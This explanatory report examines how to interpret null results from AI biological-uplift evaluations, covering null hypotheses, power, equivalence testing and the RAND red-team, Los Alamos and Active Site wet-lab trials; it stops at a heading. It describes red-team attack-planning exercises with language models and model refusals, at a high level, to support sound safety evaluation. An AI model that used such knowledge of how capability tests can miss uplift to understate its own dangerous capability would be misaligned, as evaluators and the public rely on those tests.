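# Null hypotheses, statistical power and equivalence testing for negative AI capability results

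## Uplift, baselines and the hypothesis a test starts from

Developers of large AI models and outside evaluators test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by guiding an untrained person through laboratory work on viruses. Many of these tests find no meaningful help, and the evaluator reports this negative result in a paper or in a system card, a document the developer publishes with the model describing its capability and safety tests. Negative results then inform decisions about whether to release the model and what safeguards it needs. Each negative result is a statistical claim, and its strength depends partly on whether the test presumed the model to be harmless or dangerous until the data showed otherwise.

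*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the other had the internet with AI tools blocked. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with models had completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not by itself show that the models were safe.

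Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered because so few people in either group succeeded that a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The trial therefore does not show that models provide no benefit, and Hong and colleagues do not claim that it does.

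### Trials with people and tests of the model alone

Uplift is the gain in a person's performance on a task caused by access to an AI model, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is whatever the comparison group may use, usually the internet without AI models. "No uplift" means little unless the baseline is known, because a model can greatly help people who otherwise have only a search engine but add nothing for those who can consult an expert. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likewise argues that what matters is the risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has. Baselines differ widely in practice. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. The interviewees described some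 comparison groups with basic internet search, some with other software and some with access to human experts.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised human trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that on average the groups differ only in that respect, and compare how many succeed. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 had this form. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement, whereas access to a model can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

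The cheaper and more common method does not involve human users. An evaluator scores the model's answers to a set of questions or tasks, often comparing the result with the score of human experts or novices on the same items. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of this kind, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability. One of their example answers concerns a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% is considered to lack expert-level skill, since the test is probably easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence of that skill, so more testing is needed.

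Testing a model alone and testing novices who use it can produce different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A model-only score may therefore overstate what a novice can achieve with a model, and a trial with novices may understate what a more practised user could achieve.

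The choice of task matters just as much. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. It contrasts this with the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, in which models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the laboratory work. More generally, one researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that finding no uplift on one pathway to misuse does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied.

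### An invented trial

Suppose that 200 novices attempt a task, 100 with only the internet and 100 with the internet and a model. Ten people succeed in the first group and 15 in the second. The base rate, meaning the share of the comparison group that succeeds, is 10%, and the observed uplift is 5 percentage points. If the evaluators decided beforehand that an uplift of 10 points would be large enough to matter, then 10 points is the margin.

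A test begins from a **null hypothesis**, a statement that it holds true until the data count strongly enough against it. The usual null hypothesis is that there is no uplift. The evaluators then ask how surprising their data would be if that were so. Chance alone makes the gap between two such groups vary from one trial to the next, with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100), or about 4.7 points. The observed gap of 5 points is 1.07 standard errors above zero. If the model gave no help, a gap at least that large in its favour would turn up in about 14% of trials. This is the **p-value**, here 0.14. (All the figures for this example use the simple normal approximation; an exact calculation gives a somewhat higher p-value.)

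The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also measure how probable that hypothesis is. A p-value of 0.14 therefore does not mean there is a 14% chance that the model is harmless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this misreading first in its list of 25. The calculation also assumes, among other things, proper randomisation and honest selection of the results, and a failure in any of these assumptions can raise or lower the p-value. Training does not seem to prevent these mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misreadings in every group.

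The **significance level** is the cut-off for the p-value, usually 0.05, which researchers set before they see the data. If the p-value is at or below this level, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant. The model group would have needed 19 successes for a significant difference from the comparison group, which had ten. It had 15, so the evaluators report no significant difference.

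A hypothesis test can go wrong in two ways. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. The significance level limits how often Type I errors happen over many repetitions. Lytsy and colleagues point out that it does not give the chance that a particular finding is mistaken.

The chance of a Type II error depends on **power**, the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect is real. A trial's power varies with the size of the effect, so it has to be stated for a particular size. If the model truly raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would reach significance about 64% of the time, so it would miss this doubling more than a third of the time. If the model raised the rate only to 15%, the power would be about 28%.

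A **confidence interval** gives more information than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". To build one, the evaluators test every possible uplift, not only zero. They compute a two-sided p-value for each (one that counts extreme results in either direction), and the uplifts whose p-value exceeds 0.05 form the 95% confidence interval. In a long run of sound studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect. In the example, the interval runs from about −4 to +14 points, so it includes both zero and the 10-point uplift that the evaluators said would matter.

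### The same data under opposite presumptions

Nothing in the mathematics obliges anyone to start from zero. A **superiority test** does: its null hypothesis is "no uplift", and someone has to demonstrate uplift. A **non-inferiority test** turns this round. Its null hypothesis is that uplift is at least as large as the margin, so someone has to demonstrate that meaningful uplift is absent. (An **equivalence test** does the same in both directions, ruling out large losses as well as large gains.)

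In the invented trial, the observed uplift is 5 points above zero and 5 points below the margin. It is 1.07 standard errors from each, so both tests give a p-value of 0.14 and neither rejects its null hypothesis. The table compares this result with three others the evaluators might have seen, the last from a trial ten times the size.

| Successes with internet only | Successes with the model | "No uplift until shown" | "Uplift until excluded" (10-point margin) |
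|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 15 of 100 | P = 0.14: uplift not shown | P = 0.14: uplift not excluded |
| 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | P = 0.50: uplift not shown | P = 0.009: meaningful uplift excluded |
| 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 | P = 0.002: uplift shown | P = 0.83: uplift not excluded |
| 100 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | P < 0.001: uplift shown | P < 0.001: meaningful uplift excluded |

Given the result in the first row, an evaluator who presumes safety reports no significant uplift and passes the model, while one who presumes danger reports that the trial could not exclude meaningful uplift and fails it. Both describe the data correctly. With ten successes in the comparison group, any result from 13 to 18 successes in the model group can be read both ways. The last row is less familiar but still consistent, because the model does help, but by less than the evaluators said would matter.

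The choice of null hypothesis also decides which error the significance level limits. Under "no uplift until shown", the 5% level limits false alarms, meaning reports of meaningful uplift when the true uplift is below the margin. A model that gives no help will be reported as giving uplift in at most 5% of trials. The level does not limit missed uplift, which in the example occurs 36% of the time for a model with a true uplift of 10 points. Under "uplift until excluded", the same level limits missed uplift, because a model with a true uplift of 10 points or more will pass in at most 5% of trials. False alarms become more frequent, however, and a model that gives no help would still fail the test about 24% of the time.

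The first guarantee covers only models with no uplift, but a model could provide a small uplift. With 1,000 people in each group, a true uplift of 5 points would be statistically significant about 96% of the time. An evaluator who took "significant" to mean "meaningful" would then raise a false alarm nearly every time.

With only 20 people a group, the superiority test misses a true 10-point uplift about 77% of the time, and the non-inferiority test fails to clear a harmless model about 72% of the time. The approximation is rough at this size, but the direction is clear. Both figures climb towards 95% as the groups get smaller, so with little data each test usually keeps the hypothesis it started from, whatever the model can do. A developer who wants to report no uplift therefore has an incentive to run a small trial under the superiority test and a large one under the non-inferiority test.

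Readers therefore need to know which rule a study followed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state in the abstract whether a trial is a superiority, non-inferiority, equivalence or exploratory study. Hong and colleagues state in their methods section that they ran a superiority trial. Their null hypothesis was that models do not help, and the result of 4 successes against 5 did not justify rejecting it.

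Model-only tests involve the same choice, though evaluators seldom spell it out. Suppose a model answers 27 of 50 questions correctly on a test that uses the 60% line from the troubleshooting example. Its score of 54% is below the line, but with only 50 questions, the 95% interval around that score runs from about 40% to 68%. Because the interval extends above 60%, an evaluator who presumes the skill is present until the test rules it out would not yet accept that the model lacks it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report such uncertainty along with the score.

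### Absence of evidence

The best-known warning about negative results comes from medicine, where Altman and Bland (1995), in the *BMJ* note *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the trial showed there was no difference, when usually it only failed to show one. They cited a review of 71 such trials from 1978–79, only 30% of which were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

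Altman and Bland's main example was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. According to Altman and Bland, the trial had a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance if the difference worth detecting existed.

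The maxim holds exactly when a non-significant result is equally probable whether the treatments are equally good or differ by the amount that matters. At the usual significance level, a trial of two equally good treatments gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. This trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference that mattered, so it would also have given a non-significant result 95% of the time if that difference existed. Its result therefore should not have changed anyone's mind.

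More generally, a non-significant result is evidence that an effect is absent to the extent that the result is less probable when the effect is present than when it is absent. The ratio of these two probabilities is one minus the power, divided by one minus the significance level. For the invented trial this is 0.36/0.95, or about 0.38, so the odds of a 10-point uplift versus no uplift fall to roughly two-fifths of their previous value. With 20 people a group the ratio is about 0.8, which is very weak evidence of absence. With 99% power it would be about 0.01, which is strong evidence. The maxim is strictly true when power is no higher than the significance level, nearly true when power is low, and false when power is high.

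Even this ratio uses only the fact that the result was not significant, and the actual counts can support a different conclusion. In the invented trial, the observed uplift fell midway between zero and the margin, so it favours neither. This is why Altman and Bland advise looking for an estimate of the size of an association "rather than just a P value".

The same reasoning applies to tests of the model alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and asks how much this should raise the odds that its rate of harmful answers is half a worrying rate rather than the worrying rate itself. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the result multiplies them by only about 1.3, because even a model with the worrying rate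 would often give no harmful answers to 520 prompts.

Null results in medicine can be informative. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Support for "no effect" was strong on average but varied greatly, and it was generally stronger in larger samples. But small trials can obscure a real benefit for a long time. Altman and Bland recall that only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a significant benefit, while the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. As a result, doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value.

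An evaluator still has to choose which presumption to start from. Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. They were less comfortable with the same rule in public health, where people cited a lack of evidence as grounds for doing nothing about pesticide residues in drinking water or the possible spread of BSE from cows. A claim that an AI model gives no dangerous help is a claim that a hazard is absent, so it is more like the pesticide case than the treatment case.

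## What a non-significant result can and cannot support

When a study reports no significant difference, a reader can often work out how large an uplift it could have found. The usual measure is the **minimum detectable effect**, which Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, defined as the smallest true effect that has a stated chance, typically 80%, of giving a significant result. For two groups the formula is:

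minimum detectable effect = (z₁ + z₂) × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of units randomised to each group. If a study assigns teams of three, the unit is the team, not the person. The standard deviation σ measures how much results vary among participants who have the same tools. For a success rate, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the base rate. Multiplying σ by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) gives the standard error.

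The term z₁ comes from the significance level. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.65 standard errors above zero to be significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, the observed difference would still fall short in half of all trials. The extra distance needed to reach the desired power is z₂. For 80% power, it is 0.84, so the minimum detectable effect is about 2.49 standard errors.

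Other choices change the multiplier. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* uses 2.8, which corresponds to a two-sided 5% test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which gives a multiplier of 3.42 for a one-sided test. The stricter level reduces false claims of uplift but makes a null result less informative.

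Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many participants. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with the 2.49 multiplier takes about 50 participants in each group. McCaslin and colleagues want reports of uplift experiments to state clearly what the experiment does and does not have the power to detect.

### RAND's 2024 red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND report, was one of the first controlled studies of AI and biological weapons. Its main comparison had 12 teams, or "cells", of three researchers. Each cell played a malicious group and wrote an attack plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B, so 4 cells worked without a model and 8 with one. The models dated from summer 2023.

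Four experts then scored the plans for biological feasibility and four others scored them for operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The viability score is the geometric mean of the two, so a plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets only 2.2. The internet-only cells averaged 3.52 and the cells with models averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64).

With 4 cells against 8, the square root in the formula is 0.61. Multiplying it by 2.49 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 1.5 standard deviations. An effect that large would put the average cell with a model above roughly 93% of cells without one. The 1.5 figure is slightly too low because it relies on the normal approximation. The formula from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, gives about 1.65 because it uses the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty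 in a standard deviation estimated from few cells.

Having only 12 cells limited power far more than splitting them unequally did. Bloom showed that power falls slowly as groups become unequal, and an even split of six and six would have lowered the minimum detectable effect by only about 6%.

The 12 scores have a pooled standard deviation of about 0.89 points, so 1.5 standard deviations is about 1.4 points. On the experts' scale, a gain of that size would lift an average plan from between "significant flaws" and "multiple flaws" to roughly "several modest flaws". The study had about a one in five chance of missing such an improvement and a higher chance of missing a smaller one. Mouton and colleagues describe a meaningful advantage as useful information that is not otherwise readily accessible, but they do not say how many points it would correspond to.

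According to the paper, its sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0 point. An observed gap had to be about that large to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 1.0, the observed gap would fall below that threshold about half the time, so the sample had about 50% power to detect a gain of that size. The paper also gives ten times the sample as the size needed to detect a difference of 0.22. But the detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times the sample would reduce it only to about 0.3. Reaching 0.22 would take about 20 times as many cells.

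Three extra cells, all working on the third scenario, show why the scores varied so much. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One scored 2.12 with LLM A and the other scored 1.25 with LLM B. The members of a "black" cell were very experienced with language models but lacked biological and operational experience. Their plan, made with LLM B, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. The ordinary cell with LLM B scored 3.24, so the three teams using that model on the same task were up to four points apart. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition seemed to matter more than access to a model.

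The black cell's score is hard to interpret. The cell started and finished late, and only four experts scored its plan. The plan also skipped the formal discussion round, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. After reading the cell's chat logs, Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of the academic literature, not to the model.

From this evidence, the researchers concluded that attack planning was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023, meaning that those models could not usefully assist with it. The statistical comparison cannot support a claim that broad. The method that reproduces their p-value gives a 95% confidence interval for the average gain of about −1.25 to +0.80 points, which excludes a gain of 1.4 points but includes one of half a point. For LLM A alone, which scored 0.12 points above the internet-only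 cells, the interval is about −1.8 to +2.0.

Mouton and colleagues also found no output in the chat logs that gave the model cells a meaningful benefit, and no plan in either group reached the "satisfactory" range. But the logs showed LLM A refusing many detailed questions, and refusals are better evidence about a model's safeguards than about its capability. The evidence supports the more careful conclusion they give elsewhere in the report, that they found no substantial advantage within the limits of their method and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

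Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a stronger claim from the launch of the RAND report, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and objects that the study tested only planning. Walsh adds that the score differences in this study and one by OpenAI could have been significant with many more participants. For RAND, that would have meant a finding that models made plans slightly worse. But with 12 cells, a small negative gap could easily appear even if the true effect were a modest gain.

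RAND has since published a very different assessment of newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They also dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. Their argument concerns later models, so it does not show that the 2024 result was wrong about 2023 models.

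### How far a null result should move belief

A null result multiplies the odds of an effect versus no effect by (1 − power)/(1 − significance level). *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* compares power to the sensitivity of a medical test, which is the share of sick people it catches. A null result from a study with low power is weak evidence against an effect, just as a negative result from a test that misses most sick people is weak evidence that a patient is healthy.

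At 80% power and a 5% significance level, the multiplier is 0.20/0.95. Lakens and Etz (2017), in *Too True to be Bad*, express this as odds of 1 to 4.75, so a reader who initially thought a real effect 50% probable should end at about 17%. The table applies the calculation to RAND's design, using a one-sided test and the standard deviation of 0.89. One column assumes the reader began with even odds, and the last assumes the reader already thought the gain 80% probable.

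| True gain from a model, in points | Power | Probability of that gain after a null result, from 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 48% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 40% | 73% |
| 1.4 | 82% | 16% | 43% |
| 1.6 | 90% | 10% | 30% |

"No significant difference" is thus fairly good evidence against a gain of 1.6 points but hardly any evidence against a gain of 0.3. It can reassure readers who worry only about large effects, but not those who worry about small ones. Even with 90% power, a reader who initially thought a gain was 80% likely would still be far from reassured.

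Null results from several low-powered studies can together provide substantial evidence against an effect. Lakens and Etz note that the odds multipliers from separate studies of the same effect can be multiplied together. Six independent null results at 36% power would lower the probability of an effect from 50% to about 9%, roughly as much as one null result at 90% power. This works only if no significant results have been left out. A significant result at 80% power multiplies the odds in favour of an effect by 16, which outweighs a single null result from an equally powerful study. In their example, three significant results out of six such studies favour a real effect by 38 to 1.

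As Lakens and Etz acknowledge, the multiplier uses only whether the result was significant, not the data themselves. *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* goes further and argues against reading a non-significant p-value as support for the null hypothesis, whatever the power. It recommends instead comparing how probable the data are under each hypothesis.

In RAND's case, this comparison gives the report's conclusion more support. The observed gap of −0.22 points is nearly four times as probable if models add nothing as it is if they add 0.7 points, so a 50% prior probability of a 0.7-point gain would fall to about 21% rather than 40%. This treats the standard deviation as known, which is optimistic with 12 cells. The added support comes from averaging the two models; for LLM A alone, the same calculation leaves the probability of a 0.7-point gain at about 42%.

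### Power computed from the observed effect

Power helps interpret a non-significant result only if the effect size comes from outside the data. Researchers with a null result sometimes calculate the power their study had to detect the difference they observed, as if that were the true effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this "observed power" and show that it adds nothing to the p-value. They found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after an experiment.

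For a given test and significance level, the p-value determines how many standard errors the observed difference lies from zero, and that distance determines the observed power. In a simple one-sided test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and any larger p-value gives less. In the invented trial, the p-value of 0.14 gives an observed power of about 28%, which can be calculated without seeing the data. Finding that observed power was low therefore tells a researcher nothing new about a non-significant result.

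Worse, observed power ranks null results in the wrong order. If two studies both fail to reach significance, the one with the lower p-value has the higher observed power, so this reasoning treats its null result as stronger evidence of no effect. But a lower p-value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. RAND's study is an extreme case. The cells with models scored slightly lower, so its observed power to find uplift is only about 2%. The calculation would make the study look almost unable to detect uplift because its data leaned away from uplift.

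*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, 2025) compares two hazard ratios, which measure how quickly events such as strokes occur in one group relative to another. The first is 0.86, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the second is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. Both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%, but the first result is compatible with large harm or large benefit, while the second nearly rules out any difference that would matter to a patient.

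This objection does not apply to power calculated for a hypothesised effect, because that effect does not depend on the trial's result. An evaluator can fix a margin of 10 points and calculate how often a planned trial would detect an effect of that size, which is information about the design that a p-value does not provide. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that the criticism of observed power does not extend to every calculation made after the data are collected. RAND's figure of 1.5 standard deviations depends only on the number of cells and the chosen error rates, so anyone could have calculated it before the trial began.

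Hoenig and Heisey object even to calculating power for a hypothesised effect if the calculation uses the observed variability and the power is then used to interpret the result. If two null results have the same estimate and sample size, the one with less variable data is closer to significance but also has higher computed power, so the paradox returns. This objection also applies to the conversion of RAND's 1.5 standard deviations into 1.4 points and to the powers in the table, because both use the observed spread.

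Hoenig and Heisey also show that even high power can mislead. In their example, the estimate is 2.0 and the standard error is just over 1.02, so the result narrowly misses significance in a two-sided test. The power to detect a true value of 4 was about 97%, so the non-significant result alone seems to rule out 4. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. As in the invented trial, the estimate is midway between zero and the larger value, so it is no evidence for one over the other. They therefore recommend confidence intervals for interpreting results and keep power for planning. Schmidt agrees that power for a meaningful difference can help to design the next study, but considers the interval more relevant to any claim that an effect is absent.

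### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Because the trial was so small, the paper does not claim that the AI model made no difference. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a harmless three-day laboratory procedure, five with the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model finished all three days, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

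No result in the model group could have made the final comparison significant. The internet group had three successes out of five, so even five out of five with the model would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.22 in an exact test. At a base rate of 60%, the detectable-effect formula gives a minimum detectable uplift of about 77 percentage points, but the largest possible uplift was 40 points.

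Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study lacked the power to yield significant results. They describe the data as consistent with uplift and call for more participants to measure it. But they also argue that studies of this kind should not aim mainly for significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather split a procedure into segments, record the mistakes people make in each, and watch how people use the model.

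While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but users found that its long answers slowed the work. These observations, unlike a p-value, let the researchers identify instructions for operating equipment as a point where a developer might limit misuse.

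This is a good reason to collect more than a count of successes, but a weaker reason to abandon the comparison. Watching people work can reveal how a model helps them, but it cannot establish how much more often they succeed, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs some estimate of that. Romero-Severson and colleagues reply that regulators do not currently need a single "go/no-go" answer. They also recognise that a laboratory study of every new model is impractical, and propose a few large studies to find where uplift occurs, then automated tests of each later model at those points.

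One suggested rule of thumb bases the size of the group using the model on how persistent attackers are. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up on the model after a failed attempt, the group should have at least about 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that occur about 1% of the time. With 100 people, a success with a 1% chance per person would still appear at least once in only about 63% of studies.

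## The 2025 wet-lab trial and the problem of low success rates

Active Site, a US research non-profit, ran the trial of 153 novices that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It is the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with hands-on biology. According to its plan, the trial had enough participants for a 90% chance of detecting a large benefit. But so few of them finished the work that the trial lost most of its power to detect anything smaller.

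The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone, with low-risk materials, on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and equipment but no instructions, and participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The 77 people in the model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests, were off, so blocked answers are a less likely explanation for the result than in RAND's 2024 study.

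Before the participants started, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome as completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples and the analysts did not. The superiority test was one-sided at the 5% level, so it could detect only improvement. The researchers later changed the statistical test and lowered the threshold for success at virus production. They did so before the analysts learned who was in which group, so the changes are unlikely to have been made to favour either group.

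The new test was Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with models. If models made no difference, at least four of the nine would land in the model group in 76% of random assignments, which gives the p-value of 0.759. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79.

### How the power disappeared

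Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people in each group give 90% power. They also assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. Of that group, 55% succeeded at cell culture, but only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, and 6.6% completed all three.

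Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Even if the superforecasters had been exactly right and models had doubled the success rate, the trial would have missed the effect more than half the time.

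When success is rare, the precision of a risk ratio depends almost entirely on the number of successes. On the logarithmic scale, its standard error is approximately:

standard error = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Here a and b are the numbers of successes, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, the standard error is 0.65, so the 95% interval runs from the estimated ratio divided by about 3.6 to the estimated ratio multiplied by about 3.6. If the same nine successes had come from 10,000 people in each group, the standard error would have been 0.67, so the ratio would have been no more precise.

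The 2025 wet-lab trial had a floor effect, meaning the task was so hard that nearly everyone failed, with or without help, which left few successes to compare. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

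Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed base rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and these odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%. The calculation uses chosen effect sizes rather than the observed one, so it avoids the main objection to "observed power".

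The figures still look too high. They are close to what the originally planned test would give, but Fisher's test is stricter when counts are small, and an exact calculation for it gives about 24% and 59%. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Detecting a doubling of the odds with 90% power would take roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times the actual group size.

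### Results on the separate tasks

The individual tasks had more successes than the full sequence, and the model group did better on four of the five.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
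| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

Cell culture provides the best evidence of a benefit. The difference narrowly missed significance among all 153 participants, but it was significant among the 128 who attended nearly all sessions (51 of 64 in the model group succeeded, against 40 of 64 in the internet group, p = 0.025). This restriction can undo the benefit of randomisation, because people who are making no progress may stop coming, and access to a model may affect who gives up. There is little sign of that here, since the restriction removed 13 people from the model group and 12 from the internet group, and two of those removed from each group had succeeded at cell culture.

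The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), with a median of three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues state in their discussion that access to models improved cell culture. "Probably improved" would be fairer, since the main analysis gave a p-value of 0.059 and this was one of several comparisons.

The model group's advantage in virus production partly reflects its advantage in cell culture, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 9 of 42 (21%) in the internet group and 14 of 53 (26%) in the model group produced the virus. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the model group's advantage in virus production comes from having more participants who qualified to attempt it.

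### Counting partial progress

One remedy for a floor effect is to record how far people get as well as whether they finish. A step that about half the participants pass is much more informative than one that almost nobody passes. If half the comparison group passes, a trial of this size has about 68% power to detect a doubling of the odds, compared with 34% at a base rate of 6.6%. (Both figures use the normal approximation.)

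Hong and colleagues preregistered one milestone for each task. On the four main tasks, the model group reached three of the milestones more often than the internet group and the virus production milestone at almost the same rate, but no difference was significant. The milestones came late in each task, so they also had low success rates. The widest relative gap was in RNA quantification, where 18% of the model group and 9% of the internet group reached the milestone (p = 0.084).

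In an exploratory analysis, the researchers split these four tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. If each step were an independent coin toss, the model group would lead on at least 21 of the 22 about once in 180,000 tries.

But the steps are far from independent. Participants must pass each step of a task to reach the next, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The same people also attempted all four tasks. The result is therefore closer to four related comparisons than to 22 separate ones. Four fair coin tosses have a 1 in 16 chance of all coming up heads.

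Hong and colleagues account for the order of the steps in each task by recording only the furthest step each person reached. They then use ordinal regression to estimate how much access to models multiplies the odds of getting beyond any given step. The estimated probability that models help ranges from 81% to 96% across the four tasks, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The method assumes that the multiplier is the same at every step. Cloning fits this assumption poorly because the group with model access led until the last step and then fell behind.

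Partial progress is also an imperfect substitute for success. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, but the trial ended after eight weeks and could not test this. Steps can also be hard to score. The trial credited 56 people in the model group with completing one cloning step, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined that step in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that only 29 of the 56 had taken an approach that could have worked.

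### Partial pooling

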